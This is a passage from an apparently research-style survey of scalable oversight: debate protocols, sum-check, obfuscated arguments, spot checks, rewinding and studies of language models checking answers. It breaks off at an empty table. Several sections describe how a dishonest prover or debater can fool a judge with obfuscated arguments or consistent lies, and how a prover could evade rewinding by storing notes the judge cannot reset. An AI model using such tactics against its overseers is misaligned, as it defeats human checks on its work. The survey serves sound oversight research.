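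Such a proof can even show that something does not exist. Two networks have the same shape if relabelling the points of one produces the other. A prover can show that they match by giving the relabelling. To test a claim that no relabelling works, the judge secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the shapes differ, a prover of unlimited power can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue and the prover can only guess, so it would get ten answers in a row right about once in 1,024 attempts.

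The class IP contains every problem that has an interactive proof, and Shamir showed that IP equals PSPACE. One prover and a judge who uses randomness can therefore settle the same problems as the two debaters in the 2018 theorem. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised the central tool, the sum-check protocol, which lets a prover convince a judge of the sum of a very large number of values.

Suppose the values come from g(x, y, z) = 2xy + 3yz + 4xz, and the question is their sum over the eight ways of setting x, y and z to 0 or 1. The sum is 18, but a dishonest prover claims 20. Both parties calculate with remainders after division by 101, which changes none of the numbers below.

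In the first round, the judge asks for the sum over y and z alone, as a formula in x. The true formula is 12x + 3. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 3 and 15, which add up to 18, so sending it would expose the lie. The prover instead sends 10x + 5, whose values are 5 and 15. These add up to 20, as the judge requires. The judge then picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 5, and the false formula gives 55. The prover now has to defend the claim that g(5, y, z) adds up to 55 over y and z, a claim with one fewer variable.

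| Round | Formula the prover sends | Judge's check | Judge's random choice | Claim that remains | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10x + 5 | 5 + 15 = 20 | x = 5 | g(5, y, z) adds up to 55 | 63 |
| 2 | 25y + 15 | 15 + 40 = 55 | y = 2 | g(5, 2, z) adds up to 65 | 66 |
| 3 | 25z + 20 | 20 + 45 = 65 | z = 3 | g(5, 2, 3) is 95 | 98 |

No variables are left after the third round, so the judge calculates g(5, 2, 3) directly, gets 98 and rejects the claim.

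The prover could have escaped detection if the judge had randomly chosen a number at which the false formula and the true one agree. In the first round they agree only at x = 1, where both give 15. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the chance of escape is at most 1 in 101 per round, or about 3 percent over all three. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give the general bound as md/|F|, where m is the number of variables, d is the highest power of any variable and |F| is how many numbers the judge can choose from. Choosing from 2¹²⁸ numbers makes the risk negligible.

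The prover in this example passes every check between rounds and fails only the last one. The MIT notes describe a similar prover that answers the first round honestly, lies consistently in the second and is caught only by the final calculation. So agreement between one level and the next doesn't show that a claim is true. The judge also needs to check something at the lowest level without relying on the prover.

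With three variables the judge saves little, since calculating all eight values would be easy. With 40 variables there are about a trillion values, but the judge still calculates only one, after 40 rounds of small checks. ZKProof (2020) notes that an honest prover has to do only a constant factor more work than calculating the sum. With 40 variables, that is still about a trillion steps.

ZKProof also applies the protocol to counting the triples of mutual friends in a network of n people. The judge needs about n² steps to check the count. The fastest known way to compute it takes about as long as multiplying two n × n tables of numbers. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that this multiplication can be done in about n²·²⁵ steps, a result listed in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). For a network of a million people, checking is therefore only about 32 times faster than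 solving, if we ignore constant factors. Faster ways to solve a problem can make a proof system for it less useful.

To apply sum-check to a logical question, the parties first turn it into arithmetic. For example, "A and B" becomes A × B, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. Adding up the polynomial's values over all 0/1 inputs counts the ways to make the formula true. Shamir extended this approach to all of PSPACE.

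This conversion is why random checks work so well. Spot checks can easily miss the one bad step in an ordinary proof, but in sum-check a false formula differs from the true one almost everywhere, so a single random choice nearly always exposes the difference. Nobody has a way to rewrite an essay or a research plan so that one mistake would show up wherever a judge looked.

The conversion also requires access to the inner workings of the computation. According to Computational Complexity, the proof that IP equals PSPACE doesn't carry over when the parties may query a black box, which returns answers without showing how it reached them. Bouland and colleagues have constructed a black box that lets quantum computers solve a problem for which no interactive proof exists. Human judgement is a black box in much the same sense. A debate can handle a black box more easily than an interactive proof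 can, because the judge can query the box if Alice and Bob disagree about its answer.

### Why a few extra rounds may add nothing

Sum-check has one round per variable, so the number of rounds grows with the problem. Interactive proofs are probably much weaker with a fixed number of messages. In the simplest two-message version, called AM for Arthur and Merlin, Arthur (the judge) tosses some coins and shows them to Merlin (the prover), who sends one reply. *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* (Bharti, 2026) recounts that any fixed number of messages from two upward gives exactly the power of AM, so a proof with 200 messages can settle no more problems than one with two.

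AM lies within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. It could equal PSPACE only if the hierarchy collapsed, meaning that adding quantifiers beyond some level would not capture any more problems.

The extra messages add no power because the judge can ask its random questions earlier. Suppose Merlin sends a 100-bit message, Arthur tosses coins and Merlin replies. Arthur can repeat the coin tosses until, for any particular first message, a false claim would survive with probability at most 2⁻¹¹⁰. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible first messages, so the chance that at least one of them would let a false claim survive is at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Arthur can therefore show Merlin all the coins at the start, and Merlin can send both messages together. Each such rearrangement makes the messages longer. Their length stays manageable if the number of rounds is fixed, but if the number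 of rounds grows with the size of the problem, the messages can become exponentially long.

The same rearrangement doesn't work in a debate, because Bob's reply depends on what Alice has said, so moving his turn ahead of hers changes the claim. For example, if x and y can each be 0 or 1, then for every y there is an x with x + y = 1, but no single x works for every y. This is why one more move in a debate can reach a higher level of the hierarchy, while one more random question in an interactive proof can't. By analogy, a second reviewer who asks the same standard questions whatever the first one wrote may add much less than one who responds to the first review.

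The collapse concerns which problems a judge can settle at all, so extra rounds may still save time or shorten messages. The collapse also depends on the kind of message. Bharti notes that three messages are enough for all of PSPACE if the prover and judge exchange quantum states.

### Perfect debaters and an infallible last check

In every debate theorem above, the judge treats Bob's failure to find a flaw as proof that there isn't one. If Bob overlooks the only bad gate in a million, the judge accepts a false output. Irving and colleagues also warn that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't refute. They suggest using two copies of the same model, which makes the debaters equally strong but doesn't ensure that either can find every flaw.

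Sum-check is safer in this respect than debate, where a weak Bob lets false claims through. A sum-check prover that is too weak fails to establish a true sum, but no prover can get a false one accepted except by luck.

The theorems also require a judge who gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice names Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 as the first mistake, so she can't retreat to an earlier lemma when Bob defends this one. The debate narrows to a single inference, which may still contain terms the judge has never seen. Irving and colleagues suggest that someone who knows no category theory could still check that "the free functor is unique" follows from three statements both debaters accept, but they expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on this. They also note that a judge who already believes a false claim may not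 accept any argument against it.

High average accuracy in the judge isn't enough, because a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate is right about every number from 0 to 63 except 57, which the judge thinks is prime. Alice again claims there are 19 primes, but now places the extra one at 57. Bob picks the correct half all six times and still loses. If Bob were also allowed to point out that 57 is 3 × 19, he could win, but only if the judge can multiply.

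## Proofs that assume debaters with limited computing power

When the debaters' time and computing power are limited, Alice may be able to win with an argument whose flaw neither she nor Bob can find.

### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. Bob knows she is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But no known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into a lower and an upper half, and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which, so he has to guess. Alice then divides the half he chose, and he has to guess again. After 20 guesses, the chance that his remaining range contains the factor is about one in a million.

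*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls such an argument obfuscated. It contains a few false steps, but it is too long to search, and neither debater knows where those steps are. Bob can honestly object (C1) that some step must be wrong, but this gives the judge no particular step to check. Higher-order critiques don't help, because Alice can reply (C2) that Bob should name the bad step if there is one, and Bob can only answer (C3) that he is unable to.

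The judge can't simply side with Bob, because a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost every step is right.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factoring example to defeat debate, since Bob might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof that a primality test works. They were more concerned about debates between people on physics problems, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for the wrong answer to every physics problem they were studying, and they found no way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones.

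Their method is to support the wrong answer with a related sub-claim that has about a 50 percent chance of being true, and then to support that sub-claim in the same way. In a simple version from logic, Alice defends a false claim F by picking a statement A that nobody can settle and asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it's the second, and if A is false, it's the first. She can split each of them again in a similar way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and even she doesn't know which.

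Honest arguments in the physics debates could be just as unwieldy. One had about 30 steps when it was less than half written, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. If 30 steps each have an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 74 percent.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what that debater has the resources to verify. For debaters that run in polynomial time, this reduces the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, in which a prover (Merlin) sends a single written proof and a verifier (Arthur) checks it using coin tosses. They think the loss matters in practice, because experts can often be justifiably 90 percent confident of an answer without being able to write an argument that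 a layperson could check step by step. The experts' confidence may come from having seen many similar cases.

It is still unclear how often trained models would produce obfuscated arguments. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

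### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to require Alice to explain everything. In 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater and the judge both do a manageable amount of work. Suppose a researcher writes a plan for reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, including her predictions of whether people would say that a particular study has a clear flaw. Cross-examination then settles any dispute, though the judge may have to ask people about the step Bob names.

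If the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs about T log T steps, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Obfuscation fails because each step is simple enough to check and Bob has time to go through all of them.

People disagree about many questions, so Alice may have to predict a percentage instead of a yes or no. If she predicts that 75 percent of people would call a study flawed and Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with her figure. Small errors in many such predictions could add up, so the theorem requires a limit, K, on their effect. If every predicted probability is off by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final answer can change by at most K percentage points. An average over many people's answers easily meets this condition, but a test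 of whether an odd number of people said yes does not, because one person's answer can change the result.

The number of human judgements grows with K². With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle a single challenge, and the theorem guarantees the honest side only a 60 percent chance of winning each debate. Repeating the debate raises that chance, but the result is more useful for showing how the number of judgements grows than for estimating how many would be needed in practice.

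A more basic limit is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that solves a problem quickly with shortcuts it learned in training. Suppose the model takes 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000, so the full explanation has a million steps. In a two-level debate, Alice would write only the model's 1,000 steps, Bob would pick one, and Alice would explain it in another 1,000, for a total of 2,000. This works only if Bob knows which step to pick. Otherwise, he may have to ask for all the explanations, which brings the total back to about a million.

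The same post explores a way for Bob to test whether Alice can solve the kind of sub-problem her argument relies on. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice where the factors lie. Because he knows the answer, he could expose a bluff. But for some problems, such as certain puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, Bob can't produce a realistic question together with its answer. The post leaves open which problems the test could cover.

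### Asking the critic for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. It proceeds as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities that they are true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until a person can judge it directly.

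Alice gains points if Bob's estimates at one level conflict with his estimate at the previous level in the direction she predicted, and loses points if she gets the direction wrong. The stakes rise with each level, so an honest Alice who eventually exposes Bob gains more than she lost at earlier levels.

Suppose Alice's claim depends on ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that the claim is false and that each sub-claim has a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that sub-claim into ten in the same way, his error shrinks to about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

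Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a program written as one enormous function. A reviewer may be confident that it contains bugs without being able to find any. Bob can express that doubt as a low probability, and Alice then needs better evidence, such as reliable tests, to win.

If all ten sub-claims are true and Bob is the dishonest one, he can give the same estimates, and an honest Alice can show only that he is 10 points off on whichever sub-claim she picks. The protocol has to reject some true arguments to protect the judge from obfuscated ones.

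The theorem therefore guarantees an honest Alice a minimum reward only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. If the conclusion requires ten sub-claims to all be true, ρ is 10, because each could be wrong in a different 10 percent of cases, so that one of them is always wrong. Alice must also know the answer to every sub-claim.

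Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a dishonest Alice can't gain on average even if her argument is unstable, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. But they prove only that for each strategy Alice might use, a suitable Bob exists. They construct this Bob by gradient descent that nobody could run, since every step requires knowing the true answers.

The bound on Bob's computing also contains the factor 2^(3q), because he has to consider every combination of true and false sub-claims. With five sub-claims this factor is 32,768, and with ten it is over a billion. The July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier version's main theorem, which defined stability by the probability of each sub-claim given the others instead of its overall probability.

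Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples, since it excludes proofs and any other argument in which every step must be right. The aim in 2020 was to distinguish long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and rejecting both is much easier. Irving agreed with Barnes that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. He also told another commenter that Bob has to know what Alice knows, so a much stronger Alice is as much of a problem here as in the original proposal.

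Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist when a conclusion has enough independent evidence behind it. They leave open whether a judge can tell if evidence is independent. For example, ten studies that rely on the same faulty dataset may look like ten separate reasons to believe something.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with random checks. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the remaining sub-claim.

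Suppose everyone agrees to accept a thesis if a majority of the 99 papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them are and do. If the thesis fails this test, at most 49 papers are correct and support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Even with no idea which papers those are, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, just over 1/4, of catching a lie.

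If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the thesis, a single bad paper among them would overturn the majority. Bob's chance of picking it is 1 in 50, and he would have to check all 50 to be certain.

These cases differ in their fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. A block is a set of sub-claims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice were wrong about exactly those. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that every block has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If he then picks a sub-claim at random in proportion to these weights, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever Alice's conclusion is false.

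When Alice claims 66 papers, every block includes at least 17 of them, so Bob can give each paper a weight of 1/17. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she claims two thirds of a very large number of papers, the total is 4. When she claims 50, each paper needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50.

The weights can also be unequal. Suppose the thesis requires both a particular clinical trial and a majority of the 99 papers to be sound, and Alice again claims 66. The trial gets a weight of 1 and each paper still gets 1/17, so Bob should check the trial about 20 percent of the time.

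Each further level divides Bob's guaranteed chance by ρ again, so after d levels it is 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, and the number of debates needed to catch a lie grows in proportion to 64. Opening every sub-claim at every level would instead mean checking qᵈ final claims, which is 99³ = 970,299. The saving depends entirely on how sensitive the argument is:

| Alice's argument at every level | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one three-level debate |
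|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support a thesis that needs a majority | about 4 | 1 in 64 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

An honest Alice never loses in this model, so a single loss shows that she is wrong. If each debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, 293 debates would catch it with 99 percent probability. A person answers one question at the end of each debate.

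Each new level therefore makes the question that reaches the person simpler, but it also makes the flaw less likely to be in that question. Even with ρ = 4, ten levels reduce the guaranteed chance to about one in a million.

Li and colleagues cover the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but their guarantee applies to each question instead of an average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement for the same tree of sub-claims, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 final claims.

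In 2020, Barnes and Christiano expected random checks to work only for arguments that are small, or that stay correct unless they contain many flaws. ρ makes the second condition precise. An honest Alice must still answer every sub-claim correctly, and everyone must still accept the rule that combines them.

Like the earlier debate theorems, this one assumes that the last check is right. Suppose people make random mistakes 1 percent of the time. An honest Alice would then have about a 95 percent chance of losing at least one of 293 debates. The judge would have to go by how often she loses, which would be about 1 percent of the time if she is honest and could be as little as 2.5 percent if she is lying. Telling those rates apart is possible but takes more debates, and it wouldn't help if people made the same mistake every time.

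### What the lower bound rules out

Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on the same tree of sub-claims. Even if an honest Bob and the judge work together, see the whole tree and question Alice as much as they like, they need at least ρᵈ/3 answers about the final sub-claims to be right at least two thirds of the time. For three levels (d = 3), this is at least 22 answers if ρ = 4 and 41,667 if ρ = 50.

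An example with one level and 50 papers shows why. If Bob and the judge look at only ten papers, they miss a single bad one 80 percent of the time, and in those cases they see exactly what they would see if Alice were honest. The count includes Bob's predictions of what people would say. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with the bound because Bob makes a huge number of predictions so that a person has to answer only one question.

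So better rules of debate won't make a delicate argument easy to check, and neither will extra critics who can only ask the same questions. But the bound applies to a particular way of splitting a claim, and Alice may find a less delicate argument for the same conclusion. The bound also assumes that the final questions are different and that their answers could be any combination of yes and no. If the answers are related in a known way, one answer may reveal something about the others.

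Another way to avoid the bound would be to use knowledge of how human judgement works, much as sum-check uses the inner workings of a computation. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this the way sum-check does, because it would mean reading the code that produces human judgements.

A low ρ doesn't help with mathematical proofs, because one bad step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs in Lean for mathematical sub-claims and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Large-scale training in mathematics has nevertheless used a method that Li and colleagues call debate-like, in which one DeepSeek model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

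### Replacing the critic with spot checks

All these debates need at least one debater to argue for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that this requirement and the assumption that both debaters are equally capable may be unrealistic. They remove Bob and let the judge question a single prover.

This can't work efficiently for every task that relies on a black box such as human judgement. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that some of these tasks have no efficient single-prover check. If the result depends on every black-box answer being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore require one of two kinds of structure.

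The first is robustness, meaning the result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong. The judge can then check a random sample whose size grows roughly with 1/ε. For example, Alice's claim about 66 of 99 papers still holds if up to 16 of her answers are wrong. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 99 answers are wrong, so a judge who checks one at random has about a one in six chance of finding an error. Li and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their approach in which every sub-claim has the same weight. Bob's chance is better, about one in four, because he checks only the papers that Alice says support the thesis.

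Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This adds human work, and it corrects only errors those people don't share. Their protocol also needs a procedure fixed in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice decide how to split each claim as the debate goes on.

The second kind of structure is algebraic. If the black box's answers are values of a low-degree polynomial, the judge needs to see only one answer. Any database can be put into this form, but nobody has a way to do this for human judgement.

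Spot checks work only if the prover can't change its answers after the judge reveals which ones it will check. Chen and colleagues make the prover commit to its answers with checksums or cryptography. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies instead on the prover being a program on a machine the judge controls. The judge saves a copy of the prover's state, asks one question, restores the saved state and asks the next. The restored prover has no record of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit it.

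This protocol also requires robustness, and the number of answers the judge must check again grows roughly with 1/ε. It fails if the prover can store notes somewhere the judge doesn't reset, such as a file on another machine. Guan and colleagues tried it on computations that used between 256 and about 67 million answers from a program that recognises handwritten digits. The judge checked a median of about 76 answers across this range. Checking was faster than redoing the computation only above about seven million answers, and it took an eighth of the time for the largest computation. The tasks were artificial and built to be robust, and a program stood in for human judgement, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often real work has the required structure.

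*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) relies on whoever answers a question to sign the answer digitally, rather than on an honest opponent or robustness. If a physician has signed each medical judgement behind an AI system's report, the system can prove to an employer that the report follows from those judgements without revealing the patient's records. The employer has to trust the physician to sign only genuine judgements and to keep the signing key safe.

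Signatures let the employer check the work quickly even when every answer matters, a case where spot checks fail. But the physician must still make every judgement that the computation uses, so signatures save the employer's time without reducing the task's need for expert judgement, which may be the scarce resource.

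## Measurements of how well language models check compared with how well they answer

The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. The gap is negative if the model answers better than it checks. Its size, and even its sign, can depend on how researchers measure it.

### How researchers measure the gap

The most direct method compares a model's accuracy at answering questions with its accuracy at judging answers. But a model can score well at judging without checking anything. If 90 percent of the answers are right, approving all of them gives 90 percent accuracy. Many studies therefore report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers the model accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. A model that approves everything scores 50 percent on this measure.

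Another method uses the verdicts to select answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the gap as the average accuracy of the answers that remain after a checker filters them, minus the average accuracy of all the model's answers. The checker can be the same model or a different one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses a nearly identical measure and finds that it predicts how much accuracy improves when a model keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one.

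Suppose a checker accepts 80 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. Its apparent usefulness depends on the model it checks:

| | Model that answers 50% correctly | Model that answers 90% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are right | 70% | 78% |
| Verdict accuracy minus answer accuracy | +20 points | −12 points |
| Accepted answers that are right | 67% | 95% |
| Gain from selection | +17 points | +5 points |
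| Gain as a share of the possible improvement | 33% | 47% |

For the better model, the gap is negative if we compare accuracies and positive if we measure the gain from selection. The last row divides that gain by the room left for improvement, as Song and colleagues suggest. On that measure, the checker is more useful to the better model.

Researchers can also test whether critiques help by giving a model a critique of its answer and seeing whether the revised answer is better. The model might have improved just by trying again, so a fair test also needs revisions made without a critique.

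### Recognising a flaw and naming it

Saunders and colleagues (2022) compared a model's ability to answer, to recognise bad answers and to say what was wrong with them. They trained a single model on all three tasks so that it would have the same knowledge for each.

To compare a language model's abilities to answer questions, detect flaws and write critiques on one scale, researchers had the model write two answers to each question and tested three ways of choosing between them. The first was to choose at random. The second used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. In the third, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and a person chose the answer whose critique seemed less serious. For artificial tasks with known answers, a program replaced the person.

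Both the model's estimates and its critiques did better than choosing at random, except on tasks the model couldn't do at all. Which of the two did better varied by task. Estimates beat critiques on summaries and on 3-SAT, a puzzle where each letter must be assigned true or false so that every clause in a list holds. On these tasks, the model sometimes recognised a bad answer but could not say what was wrong with it. On summaries, the gap between estimates and critiques showed no sign of shrinking in larger models.

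Critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions. One possible reason is that the program discarded false critiques, but nothing corrected the model's estimates. For example, if the model answers that 505,579 + 900,050 is 1,505,629, a critique might be that the second digit should be 4. To confirm this, one only has to add 5 and 9 to get 14 and check that nothing carries over from the next column.

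Later models are still better at recognising a bad answer than at locating the flaw. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on checking 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians had already graded the solutions step by step. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 90 percent when its judgements of the steps were used to decide whether a whole solution was correct, but 71 percent when it had to identify the first faulty step. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86 percent on the first task and 52 percent on the second. A model that always reported no error would have scored 50 percent.

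Weaker models came close to doing that. Llama 3.3 70B's scores imply that it named the first faulty step in only about 1 percent of the flawed solutions.

Training can make a model better at identifying flaws, but the model may still report flaws that aren't there. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to hide bugs in code, then trained a critic model on people's ratings of its critiques. The critic caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than experienced reviewers, who took a median of about 50 minutes per example. Longer critiques tended to catch more bugs but also to report more nonexistent ones. Reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

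### Tasks with and without a gap

A model can learn to check answers it cannot produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an experiment on round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. After training, a billion-parameter model accurately told correct trips from incorrect ones but could not produce a single correct trip. The paper also proves that learning to verify need not raise the probability of producing a correct answer by more than a constant factor, so a probability that starts at one in a billion can remain tiny.

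A task that is easy to check in theory may still be too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues had models solve 288 small sudoku puzzles and filter their own solutions. Filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 9 to 26 percent, but it changed the accuracy of the three smaller Qwen-2 models by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models lacked the reasoning ability needed to check a sudoku.

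They also found almost no gain on trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 percent correctly, and filtering added at most 0.3 points. They attribute this to a model needing the same knowledge to state a fact as to confirm it.

The gap also depends on who wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check each other's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Checkers were more likely to accept right answers when the problems were easy, and less likely to catch wrong answers when stronger models had written them. With strong answerers, GPT-4o was sometimes hardly more useful as a checker than a 7-billion-parameter model, because neither helped much. Song and colleagues likewise found that the gain from selection rises with the checker's ability and falls with the answerer's. These results are discouraging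 for scalable oversight, in which the checker is weaker than the answerer.

Lu and colleagues studied 37 models and found that those better at solving problems also judged answers more accurately, but gained no more from checking their own answers. This may be partly because newer models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73 percent of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The gain from checking also shrank as the checker became more similar to the solver.

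### Facts that a model has half learned

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how the gap develops as a model learns a fact. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact and repeatedly tested whether they could state it, confirm it and reject a false version.

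At first the models could neither verify nor state the invented facts. With more training they could verify a fact but not yet state it, and with still more they could usually do both. The gap between verifying and stating was large only at an intermediate level of exposure. It reopened when training continued on unrelated facts, because the models lost the ability to state the invented facts faster than the ability to verify them.

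Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models by asking about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which differ in how much people write about them. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for 50 percent of basketball games from around 2013. When the researchers proposed scores, it accepted 80 percent of the right ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. Random guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the scores, so the raw percentages exaggerate the gap between checking and answering.

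If two friends disagree about such a score and one is right, GPT 5.4 would accept only the correct claim about 70 percent of the time when asked about each. It would accept both claims 10 percent of the time, reject both 18 percent, and accept only the wrong claim 2 percent.

This result is compatible with the near-zero gain on trivia. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves, whereas Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers. A model is probably inclined to accept a wrong answer it has just produced.

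How well a model checks answers can depend heavily on which wrong answer it is shown. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with an updated one, the models stated only the new version but accepted both the old and the new. Commercial models made a similar mistake with the weekly music charts, where they were worse at rejecting a song that had held the stated position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another top-ten song. More reasoning did not eliminate this difference, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong claims.

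### Changing only the checker

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, tested whether a checker picks better answers than a simple vote. Small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered each mathematics problem four times, and the most common answer was the baseline. If the answers differed, a checker saw one solution for each distinct answer, but not how many votes each answer had. The checker had to quote the facts each solution relied on, mark whether the solution used them correctly and say whether the solution was sound. A fixed rule then chose an answer the checker had judged sound, or kept the majority answer if there was none.

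The researchers used two checkers with the same answers, instructions and rule. One was the model that had written the answers, and the other was gpt-oss-120b, a stronger reasoning model with 117 billion parameters. The researchers also let gpt-oss-120b choose an answer after reasoning in its own way.

| Change in accuracy compared with voting | School word problems | Competition problems | Engineering entrance exam |
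|---|---|---|---|
| The solver checks its own answers | −3.3 points | −2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120b checks them in the fixed format | +5.0 points | +5.9 points | +3.5 points |
| gpt-oss-120b chooses freely | +5.6 points | +9.6 points | +12.7 points |

The last of the three losses from self-checking could be due to chance. On the school problems, self-checking corrected 18 wrong majority answers but made 57 correct ones wrong. With gpt-oss-120b in the same format, the figures were 61 and 2.

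The solvers often looked at the right evidence and misread it. In one problem, a customer pays $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four. The solver quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that charged for every mowing.

Agrawal and colleagues also calculated how reliable a check must be to overrule a vote. In an early sample of the school problems, an answer with three of the four votes was right 78 percent of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 10 percent of the time. The checker must be about 32 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one for its approval to make the lone answer the better choice. The self-checking models were only 1.6 times as likely, so their approval raised the lone answer's chance of being right from about 10 percent to about 15 percent. For gpt-oss-120b the ratio was 47.5, which raised the chance to about 84 percent.

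This is good evidence that self-checking can be worse than no checking. It is weaker evidence that verification is easier than generation, because Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how well gpt-oss-120b solves the original problems itself. gpt-oss-120b was also more than nine times the size of the largest solver, so this was not a test of a weaker model supervising a stronger one.

### Weak critics and strong revisers

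Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tried the arrangement that oversight needs, in which a strong model answers a question, a weaker one criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The critic could help just by suggesting that the strong model check a missing condition, without having to solve the problem or decide whether the final answer was right.

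| Task | One attempt, strong model alone | One attempt, after a weak critique | Sixteen attempts, strong model alone | Sixteen attempts, after weak critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
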